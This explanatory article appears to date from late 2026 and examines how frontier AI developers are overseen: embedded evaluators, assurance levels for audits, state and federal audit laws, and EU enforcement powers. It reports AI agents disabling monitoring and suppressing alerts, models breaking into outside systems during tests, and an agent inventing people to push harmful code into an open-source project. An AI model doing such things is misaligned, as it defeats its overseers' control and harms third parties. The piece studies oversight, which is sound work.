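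The White House accord that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed later that month contained a weaker pledge. Anthropic says the companies promised to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI, quoted by ITPro, says it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. Under either description, a company could plausibly keep the promise by hiring one outside group for one limited job. That could still break the pledge its chief executive made on 12 September, so it matters which pledge people hold the company to.

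### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October, about five weeks after the pledge. Six METR employees have office space, company laptops and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, another Reuters story. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks, as UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds. (Alignment is the problem of making a model do what its developers intend.)

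Customer data, legally privileged material and the models' architecture (how their internal components fit together) remain off limits to the evaluators. The first two exclusions are easy to defend. Anthropic says it withholds architectural details because they could leak through evaluators, who may also work for other companies, but that it will generally try to share them, after internal approval, when the stakes warrant it.

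That exclusion could still deprive METR of important evidence. In its spring report, METR judged that monitoring models' written reasoning was likely to work, partly because information about architecture showed that the companies' best models could not carry out long chains of step-by-step reasoning without writing them down. If a developer changed its architecture so that a model could do more of its reasoning without writing it down, an evaluator would want to know, and at Anthropic it would now need the company's approval to find out.

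METR can publish its analysis of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto it. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR thinks a redaction is excessive, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted text. In June, by contrast, OpenAI's lawyers and press staff had to approve METR's post. In the negotiations that preceded the Anthropic terms, both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, Reuters reported.

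So far these terms apply only to METR, the sole evaluator in the top of three access tiers that Anthropic is setting up. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need permission to publish, while those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. SecureBio is in the lowest tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio wider rights after the review. Until then, the company can block an outside report on one of the most serious dangers its models pose. There may be a case for that, because a careless report on biological weapons could itself be dangerous, but narrow redactions would address the same concern.

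METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an early report from inside the company published on 5 November, examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR says it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories announced three weeks earlier, though the assessment may have run under different terms.

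Anthropic said the redactions aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. This reason is convenient for Anthropic, but it is also a good one for anyone worried about the speed of AI progress. METR disclosed the redactions and included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. However, they can't check METR's interpretation of the redacted evidence, and METR says much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Readers therefore have to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement because METR doesn't profit from selling Claude, but is still much worse than being able to check the evidence themselves.

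### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's November arrangements are narrower and vary considerably by assessor. Apollo Research will place six people in the company for four months. thezvi reproduces the four claims they will assess: that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong testing does not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo will publish two reports, which will also list the questions it could not assess.

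METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning to date. This kind of training rewards a model for good results on tasks, which can also teach it to cheat. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed, using checkpoints and records from the run, and can set its own priorities within it. METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment, as OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote. The two have also tentatively agreed to another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring but have not settled its scope.

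Transluce, a research lab, has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of the tests OpenAI uses to check models' alignment late in training. It can't tell the public what it finds about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A second assessment of about eight weeks may follow in early 2027, with information on how test results affect release decisions. Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model as it works), will help monitor and debug training runs. It will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. This looks like contract work to thezvi, and it is certainly closer to helping a company than to monitoring it.

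Apollo's terms can be set beside METR's at Anthropic, because both groups sent six people and both companies described the result as deep access.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The company's risks, incidents and practices | Four claims about models subverting their developers' intentions |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information | Employees OpenAI has approved; Apollo may suggest others |
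| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Information it cannot feasibly provide, or that raises security or intellectual property concerns |
| Publication | No company veto | Apollo's own conclusions, with limits on the evidence |
| Redactions | Narrow categories fixed in advance; METR may object publicly | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable; Apollo may explain the effect |

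The biggest practical difference may be in how evaluators can use what employees tell them. Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Under the rule on employee conversations, Apollo can't publish this on the engineer's word alone. It would need either proof from another source, perhaps the system's records, or OpenAI's formal confirmation.

The rule has some merit, since employees misremember things and pass on rumours. But some failures leave no record, and the company decides whether the public learns the details of those. Apollo's right to report a refusal gives OpenAI some reason to cooperate, because a series of refusals would look bad. How well this works will depend on how specifically Apollo can describe what OpenAI refused to confirm.

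Apollo also has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who approaches it without prior approval. An employee who wants to report that a manager ignored a warning will probably mind this, and those are the reports an outside monitor most needs to hear. The arrangement doesn't meet the standard METR proposed on 14 October, that developers should allow private interviews with staff.

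Critics say OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Besides the missing access to internal messages, thezvi points out that the engagements are short pilots and that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher who recently lost his job at OpenAI, understood Altman to have promised continued access. He says he watched outside assessors negotiate for small improvements, and that when he asked colleagues why the assessors needed to negotiate at all, nobody had a good answer.

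OpenAI says it is giving assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, which it says it chose because they matter most for checking important safety claims. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not yet on the approved list, and that they have a way to get company statements about things they learn informally. It presents the programme as a first phase and links it to the White House accord. thezvi finds it plausible that the programme satisfies the accord, but notes that OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention what Altman pledged on 12 September.

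The critics are right about OpenAI's promise. Its announcement offers "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", which is less access than an employee has. Anthropic has come much closer to keeping its own pledge, despite the exclusions. But the narrow scope of OpenAI's assessments may make them more useful, because Apollo has four specific claims that its evidence could contradict, while a team free to look at everything might come back with only general impressions. The danger is that if METR finds little wrong with OpenAI's largest training run, OpenAI can truthfully say so, and many people will take this as a verdict on the whole company. Brundage and colleagues' warning about abstraction errors applies to this case.

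### Bank examiners and teams of six

Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision. A large bank knows its own risks better than any outside observer, so regulators station examiners inside it to spot dangerous risk-taking in time. According to Clubic, Anthropic admits that the parallel is imperfect.

Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, thinks the comparison with bank examiners weakens the company's case. He told Global Security Mag that large banks get teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and a process backed by decades of experience, and that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. In his experience of security audits, a small team finds real problems in the areas it reaches, and the rest is "sampling error dressed up as assurance". Employee-level access also gives evaluators the same volume of risk reviews, training records and incident reports that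 employees handle. He expects that a team of six that also designs its own tests would spend most of its time keeping up with this material.

Krell's firm sells security services, and he offers no figures for how much a team of six can cover, but his argument is persuasive as far as it goes. It applies mainly to reassuring findings. A serious failure found by six people is real however little else they read, but if they find nothing, they have still learned little about the parts of the company they never reached. A small team can still be a deterrent if it chooses what to examine and the company can't predict the choice. METR's position at Anthropic seems to allow this, but Apollo's work at OpenAI mostly doesn't, because it covers agreed claims, models and periods.

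Evaluators could use AI to get through more material, but the results so far are discouraging. Mother Jones reports that Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, wrote afterwards that the output of the investigators' AI agents was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Models may improve, but if evaluators have to use the developer's own model to investigate the developer, they will need a way to check that it isn't hiding anything.

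Another answer is to send more evaluators. Anthropic is in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face, and has brought in the consultancy Accenture. Krell suggests watching whether the number of embedded evaluators grows as the models become more capable. This is a sensible test, and outsiders can apply it if Anthropic keeps announcing the size of the teams.

The banking comparison has other weaknesses besides numbers. METR keeps its team at Anthropic separate even from METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets but makes it harder to notice when two developers have the same problem. A bank regulator can notice this by comparing its examiners' reports. Bank examiners also work for a public authority, and a bank can't choose them, negotiate what they may see or refuse to have them back. Anthropic and OpenAI, however,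 choose their evaluators, which experts cited by NDTV consider a threat to independence. When a bank examiner finds a serious problem, the regulator can order the bank to fix it, whereas METR can only publish the unredacted part of its findings.

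## The case for a regulated audit profession

METR and Apollo Research each negotiated their own terms, so readers have to study the contract behind a finding to judge how much weight to give it. Brundage and colleagues argue that such one-off agreements can't support public trust. Developers usually keep the terms confidential, have a large say in what outside evaluators test and publish, and sometimes don't name the evaluators. A developer can also choose an evaluator who asks for less.

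Their paper proposes an audit system for AI similar to the one in finance. A company listed on an American stock exchange must hire an outside auditor, who examines confidential records and publishes an opinion that investors can use. Auditors follow common standards, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects their work. Congress created the board after accounting scandals at the energy company Enron and elsewhere. For AI, Brundage and colleagues want written standards, accredited auditors and a non-profit "auditor of auditors" similar to the board. This body could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, and could withdraw accreditation from auditors who do poor work. Government would have the final say over the body's standards.

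Accredited auditors would hold a basic certificate in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and could add endorsements in fields such as cybersecurity or biosecurity. Lead auditors would own no shares in the company they audit, and would observe a cooling-off period when moving to or from a developer. Their firms would keep auditing separate from consulting.

The paper proposes leaving most of the auditing to private organisations, because governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists and to adapt as fast as the companies do. Splitting the work also prevents any one institution from holding all the power over AI oversight. The paper's authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could become accredited auditors, so some of them have a stake in the proposal. But the paper openly discusses the failures of financial auditing. It treats the collapses of Enron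 and Wirecard, a German payments company, as a warning about auditors who earn most of their income from a few large clients.

### Four levels of assurance

An "audit" could mean three weeks of testing or several years of inspection. Brundage and colleagues therefore grade audits by AI Assurance Level (AAL), from 1 to 4. The grade describes how much confidence the audit supports, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with great confidence, at AAL-4, that a company's safeguards are very poor.

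| Level | Typical length | Rough cost | Feasibility, as the paper judged it in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Possible already |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, if large investments begin soon |
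| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, if large investments begin soon |

The paper describes its cost estimates as very uncertain, and they may be too low. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a news article reposted by the office of state senator Jerry McNerney. The computing alone was worth as much as the paper expects a whole AAL-1 audit to cost.

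At AAL-1, an auditor examines one system. The auditor can send requests to several versions of the model, read its chain of thought and switch off its safety filters. The company also provides an overview of its safeguards, an organisation chart and interviews with a few key staff. The auditor relies on the company's account of how it trained the model and whether staff follow the written policies. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. This provides little evidence about the company's other models, and the auditor would miss any deliberate concealment. The paper counts METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits.

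An AAL-2 audit covers one or more systems and the company's wider practices. The auditor gets partial access to the models' internals, samples of training and testing logs, records of past decisions and incidents, and interviews with staff from several departments. The auditor repeats some of the company's tests and checks that the model under examination is the one customers use. Most conclusions rest on direct evidence, but the auditor still assumes that the samples are representative and that the company isn't actively lying. The audit can support a finding that the company followed its release procedure for a particular launch. It can expose carelessness and cherry-picked results, but probably not a secret training run.

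At AAL-3 the auditor has full access to every model and can examine any system or decision, along with internal messages about safety. The auditor also checks that all of the company's computing power went where the company claims. This could support the conclusion that no undisclosed training run above an agreed size took place. The auditor relies very little on the company's statements, but has to trust that the monitoring equipment works and that nobody has compromised it.

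AAL-4 is for cases where a rich and determined company may be trying to cheat. Several separate teams make unannounced inspections, logs show any tampering, and checks built into the hardware confirm what the chips have been running. Auditors accept almost nothing on the company's word alone. The remaining risks are evasion methods that nobody has thought of and unknown flaws in cryptography. According to the paper, governments might need this level of confidence to verify an AI agreement between the United States and China.

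They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, which they define as systems no more than a year behind the best. AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the most advanced developers, for example those that have produced a system within three months of the state of the art in the past year. They recommend only research and pilots for AAL-3 and AAL-4 for now. This is realistic, but even if every developer followed the advice, auditors would still be assuming that the companies were honest.

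### One claim at each level

Suppose a developer claims that nobody inside the company, human or AI agent, uses a certain model without monitoring.

An auditor working at AAL-1 would read the monitoring policy and ask the people in charge how it works. The auditor could then report that the policy exists and that nothing in the documents or interviews contradicts the claim, but would have to trust that employees follow the policy.

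At AAL-2, the auditor could choose a sample of teams and weeks, compare records of the model's use with records from the monitoring system, and ask engineers about exceptions. If one of the sampled teams had switched the monitor off for a week, the auditor would probably find out. If the auditor found no gaps, they could conclude that monitoring covered internal use in the sampled teams and weeks. A team outside the sample could still have used the model unmonitored, as could anyone with a copy that the company hadn't listed.

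An AAL-3 auditor could, with software, match all the computing power used to run the model against the monitored sessions instead of checking a sample. The auditor would then investigate any computing that matched no session. If the records were genuine, the auditor could conclude that monitoring covered essentially all internal use.

That proviso is serious because OpenAI's own agents have been able to disable monitoring. An agent that did this could leave false records even if every employee were honest. In the paper, AAL-4 is meant mainly to catch deception by companies, but logs that show tampering would also help against a deceptive model. Only at AAL-4 could an auditor say that the claim holds even if a person or an AI agent had tried to fake the evidence.

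### Why findings need an expiry date

An audit finding can become misleading within a month even if the model hasn't changed, because the developer might have connected the model to a new tool, loosened a filter or started routing some requests to a different version. Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and the kinds of change that would require a new review. After such a change, the certificate would lapse or drop to a lower grade until the auditor had looked again. The finding about monitored internal use, for instance, might lapse when the company replaced its monitoring software.

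Different parts of a company need checking at different intervals. The paper suggests a deep review of governance and safety culture once or twice a year, with extra reviews after events such as a training run, a release or a serious incident. Software would continuously monitor the fastest-changing parts, such as a product's settings. Aviation already applies the same principle, requiring an organisation to apply for an amendment to its approval if it changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements.

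It is difficult to decide how big a change to an AI system must be to invalidate its certificate. Financial auditors have thresholds for which changes matter, but according to the paper, nobody has agreed on any for AI. A developer that updates its products every week will hardly ever hold a valid certificate if the threshold is too low, while too high a threshold will let companies go on displaying certificates for systems that no longer exist.

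### Illinois, California and the federal bill

Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers in July 2026. In September, California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would impose one audit duty on large developers and a stricter one on very large developers.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | FRONTIER Act: large developers | FRONTIER Act: very large developers |
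|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have an audit | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue in the previous year | SB 813 obliges nobody | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| How often | Yearly, from 2028 | No schedule in SB 813 | Yearly | Ongoing, with a report at least every six months |
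| Auditor | An independent third party | Auditors that the state designates (SB 813) or registers (AB 1405) | An independent third party with proven competence | A federally licensed organisation |
| Standard | The developer's own safety framework | Controls needed to comply with state law | The developer's own framework, which must meet federal minimum requirements | Whether safeguards are adequate for the benefits to outweigh the catastrophic risk |
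| Who receives the report | The public (redacted), the state emergency agency and the attorney general | SB 813 doesn't specify | The public, federal officials and participating state attorneys general (all redacted) | A Commerce Department official and the developer at the same time; the public gets a redacted copy |
| Status | Law; in force from January 2027 | Law; SB 813's criteria due by January 2028 | Proposal | Proposal |

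Illinois's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A first penalty would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered. According to a fact sheet from Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments, the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and a summary and a redacted report must be published within 30 days.

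SB 813 does not require any developer to hire an auditor, according to the text of the law in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). It does less than the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney suggests in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, which presents it as a first-in-the-nation framework for independent assessments. A state agency has until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organisations", which will report to the state each year on their own methods and funding. Companies have one incentive to be audited, which is that a court may consider an audit in a case about harm from an AI system, though the audit won't settle the case. CIO Dive reports that AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

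California is therefore regulating the supply of auditors, while Illinois is creating demand for them. The Illinois audit requirement takes effect the day California's criteria are due, so companies may well hire their first auditors before California has designated any.

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a June draft that already included federally licensed auditors and twice-yearly reports, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred it to two committees that day. It was still a proposal in late November, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January.

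Of these measures, the duty on very large developers in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) comes closest to what Brundage and colleagues want. The licensed organisation would get unredacted records and access to staff, and would examine internal use as well as public releases. If it decided that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to tell the government, which is a workable form of expiry. An Illinois finding, by contrast, could stand for a year. The Midas Project examined three OpenAI releases from June to September 2026 alone, so a yearly report could easily be several models out of date.

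If Congress passed the bill, the Illinois audits might never begin. A *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office says that the bill would stop states from imposing new audit duties of this kind, and names SB 315 among the laws the bill targets. The federal audit of large developers closely resembles the Illinois one, which would limit the loss.

### What should auditors measure against?

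Auditing a company against its own framework has the advantage that the auditor knows what to look for. With access to the company's records, the auditor could quickly settle disputes such as the one between the Midas Project and OpenAI over missing risk levels.

But a company that writes its own standard can also lower it, as four developers did with their pause pledges. An Illinois auditor would measure those developers against their current frameworks. A company with a vague framework might pass more easily than one that occasionally breaks a demanding framework. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that existing regulations contain few substantive standards to audit against.

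The test for very large developers avoids this problem, but it would require the licensed organisation to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute, in one of several listed ways, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. There is no accepted method for estimating the chance of such an incident, let alone for weighing it against benefits such as faster medical research, so two honest auditors could examine the same evidence and disagree. Applicants for a licence would have to submit their methods for approval, which would at least make the disagreements easier to trace.

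### Box-ticking and scarce auditors

Both critics and advocates of auditing worry that it turns into box-ticking. Once a test score becomes a requirement, companies work on the score instead of the danger it was supposed to measure. Standards bodies also take years to revise their rules, whereas AI capabilities can change within months. Brundage and colleagues propose writing lasting goals into the standards and letting auditors choose and update their methods. Similarly, under the federal bill, an organisation would lose its licence if its methods became obsolete. But the more freedom auditors have, the more a company gains by looking for a lenient one. The proposal therefore depends heavily on the body that inspects the auditors, and no such body exists yet for frontier AI.

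Even a rigorous audit may not change what a developer does. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, has said that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". The FRONTIER Act would partly address this. A very large developer would have 14 days to explain how it will respond to the recommendations, and the auditor would then give a signed opinion on whether the response is adequate. The fines of up to $1 million a day cover failures to respond and false statements, among other things. But the bill mostly leaves the question of when a developer must fix a problem to later regulations.

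There are also very few people who can do this work. The bill's drafters seem to have anticipated this, because the duty on very large developers would begin a year after the government first licenses an organisation that can take on a client. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic researchers and pairing large accounting firms with small specialist groups. These measures would help, but they wouldn't produce experienced auditors quickly.

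The shortage of clients may be harder to fix. In other fields, rules often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the auditor's fees. An auditor that earned all its income in equal shares from the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's index would still get 11% from each. The paper concedes that AI may need a higher limit, or auditors with plenty of other business.

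Fear of lawsuits could shrink the supply further, since small auditors might turn down the riskiest models. The federal bill would protect licensed organisations from almost all claims arising from a catastrophe, except where their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Brundage and colleagues support legal protection but advise against blanket immunity, which the bill comes close to granting. Victims would have little chance of compensation from a careless auditor, though they could still sue the developer, and the auditor could lose its licence.

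### Capture and regulatory moats

In September 2026 Bogen's organisation published a paper she co-wrote that warns about capture and "regulatory moats". Capture means that auditors, or the officials who supervise them, come to serve the industry they are supposed to check. A regulatory moat is a set of rules that established companies can afford to follow but smaller rivals can't. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports these warnings and notes that OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, while Anthropic and Microsoft have suggested similar ideas. Industry support for a rule is a reason to look closely at who benefits, though it doesn't prove that the rule is bad.

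To guard against capture, Brundage and colleagues propose an oversight board with many members from outside both AI and auditing, and with several governments sharing the power to appoint and remove them. The federal bill would send assessments of very large developers to the government at the same time as to the developer, so the company couldn't soften them first. Congress's watchdog would report every year on whether the licensed organisations were independent. These protections are useful, but under both Illinois law and the federal bill the developer would still choose its auditor and would normally pay for the audit.

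Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, responds to the worry about moats that the bill covers only a handful of companies and leaves start-ups alone, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The figures support him, since a company reaches the lower tier only after spending $1 billion on AI in three years. If it paid for an AAL-2 audit every year at the paper's minimum estimate of $1 million, the fees would be 0.3% of that spending. Officials could later raise the thresholds but not lower them.

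Voluntary audits seem more likely than mandatory ones to protect established AI developers from competition. SB 813 applies to AI systems of any size, and if courts, insurers and government buyers come to expect an audit, a start-up that can't afford to spend several hundred thousand dollars on one will be at a disadvantage, even though no law requires it.

Both Illinois and the federal bill require audits only of companies above a minimum revenue, so a company that spent billions on a powerful model but used it only internally could also escape the audits. Brundage and colleagues mention Safe Superintelligence, a developer that doesn't prioritise releasing products, as the kind of company that market pressure may not affect.

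The Center's paper also objects that the industry's proposals mostly target catastrophes and may miss harms to civil rights and liberties. This is a fair description of the FRONTIER Act. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors examine a wider range of harms, including emotional dependence on chatbots, but none of their four risk categories specifically covers discrimination. An auditor could follow either plan fully without checking whether a model treats some groups of people worse than others.

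## The case for monitoring by the state

Supporters of state monitoring want a public agency to check developers' safety practices, because only a government can punish a company for refusing to cooperate. METR sees what Anthropic has agreed to show it, and Apollo Research talks to the employees OpenAI has approved. The evaluators would lose this access if the company ended the arrangement, and supporters argue that a company has the most reason to end it when it has something to hide. Even under the Illinois audit law, a developer chooses and pays its own auditor.

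A government can compel a company to hand over evidence and fine it for misleading answers. It can also work with classified information. To judge whether a model would help someone attack a power grid or build a radiological weapon, a tester needs to know what attackers can already do, and governments keep much of that information secret. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, said in November 2026 that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology.

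Finally, a government can order a remedy, such as the withdrawal of a model, whereas METR can only publish its findings.

### What the EU can demand

The European Union has the widest powers of this kind. Its AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, and further duties on those whose models pose "systemic risks". These include biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). Developers of such models, including American and Chinese companies, must assess and reduce these risks. The duties began to apply in 2025, but only since 2 August 2026 has the European Commission, the EU's executive, been able to enforce them, which it does through its AI Office.

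Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the office's main powers as an escalating sequence. If the office suspected that a developer was testing dangerous models in an environment they could escape from, it might start with an informal dialogue and could then demand documents. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the official text of this power, a request must state its purpose, a deadline and the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. A company's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the company remains responsible for what they say.

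If the answers are insufficient, the office may evaluate the model. The European Commission's *Article 92* also allows an evaluation to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel, the independent experts who advise the office.

The evaluators could get deep access. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the detailed rules, lists source code, model weights, the computers that run the model and every level of access the company gives its own employees. The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging of what the evaluators do, so the company couldn't learn the test questions and prepare the model for them. By comparison, Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from METR by default.

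The European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission to request that a company add safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company that ignores such a request risks a fine. The Commission can require safeguards against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern, but a recall only has to be necessary and appropriate. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings.

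A company can also offer commitments to the Commission, which can make them binding. Four developers weakened their pause pledges when competition made them inconvenient. If the Commission had made those pledges binding, the developers couldn't have rewritten them on their own.

The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A developer with an annual turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam argues in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* that an order to stop using a system could hurt more than a one-off fine.

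| Power | When the Commission may use it | Known use by 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Information request | To check whether a developer complies with the Act | More than 30 |
| Compulsory evaluation | When the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk | None announced |
| Corrective measure | When necessary and appropriate; some safeguards need an evaluation first | None announced |
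| Fine | After giving the company its preliminary findings and at least 21 days to respond | None announced |

### Four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first requests in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One went to developers of very advanced models and concerned safety and security. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data, and concerned copyright and transparency. The total number of requests therefore overstates how much the office was doing on safety.

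The more important requests went to OpenAI and Anthropic. During tests in the summer, both companies' models had broken into other organisations' systems, and both companies told the Commission before the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. They also handed over documents voluntarily. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office judged these documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Supporters of state monitoring could cite the formal requests as an example of what they want, since an embedded evaluator who received insufficient documents could only ask again.

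The Commission wants to know how many incidents happened, whether they affected European companies and how the two developers have changed their risk assessments since. It received their replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, citing anonymous sources, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only the requests and the replies.

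The companies may have a good defence, because the AI Act exempts some research and development, and the incidents happened during tests. Constantin reports that some lawyers think the Commission therefore has no authority over testing. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, also say the current rules don't cover research, testing or development. In The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, a Commission spokesman rejects this, saying the Commission can enforce the law from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. Bloomberg's sources suggest a related argument, that the incidents show a failure to assess risks during internal research.

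METR has argued that much of the danger comes before release, when a developer tests a model or uses it internally. If the companies' lawyers are right, the regulator with the most power over AI developers could do little until the model was released.

### What developers owe California and New York

American states have asked for less. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, after the governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). The California Legislature's *SB 53* requires large frontier developers to "write, implement" and publish a safety framework. The word "implement" makes following the company's own policy a legal duty, and the Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI's missing risk levels depends on that requirement.

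The framework must describe how the company governs itself, protects unreleased model weights and responds to incidents. The company must review the framework every year and, before releasing a new frontier model, publish a report on the model's abilities, intended uses and catastrophic risks.

Some information goes only to the state. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, all frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer.

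The law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to evade monitoring counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An attack that damages another company's computers but injures nobody may therefore not qualify. Agents that suppress monitoring alerts, as OpenAI's did, come closer to meeting the definition, but the developer is the first to judge whether the danger was serious enough to report.

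New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles the Californian law but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after establishing that it happened. The act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Both laws depend heavily on developers' reports about themselves. In the "fire alarm" oversight that McCubbins and Schwartz described, citizens raise complaints about an agency, whereas a developer in California has to report itself. A company that hides an incident risks a penalty, but only if the state finds out, and neither law provides for inspections. The laws do give officials some facts that customers never see, and a false report to the state is riskier for a company than a vague blog post.

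### Government testers who need permission

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, test advanced models, sometimes before release. They are public bodies, but like METR and unlike the EU's AI Office, they get the models through agreements with developers and can't demand them.

Such testing is thorough when a company cooperates fully. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers access to its systems at several stages of development, including non-public versions, and to internal security information. The researchers also worked with early safeguards and data from classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests, and looked for ways around these defences. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic used the findings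 to change its defences. Testing before launch is especially useful because the company can still fix a weakness before attackers find it.

AISI also tests whether models misbehave without being told to. In a cybersecurity exercise in 2026, it recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In one case, an agent tried to add harmful code to a real open-source project and invented people to persuade a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, so the numbers are weak evidence of how models behave in ordinary use. The exercise also shows that a government's test can endanger outsiders much as a company's can.

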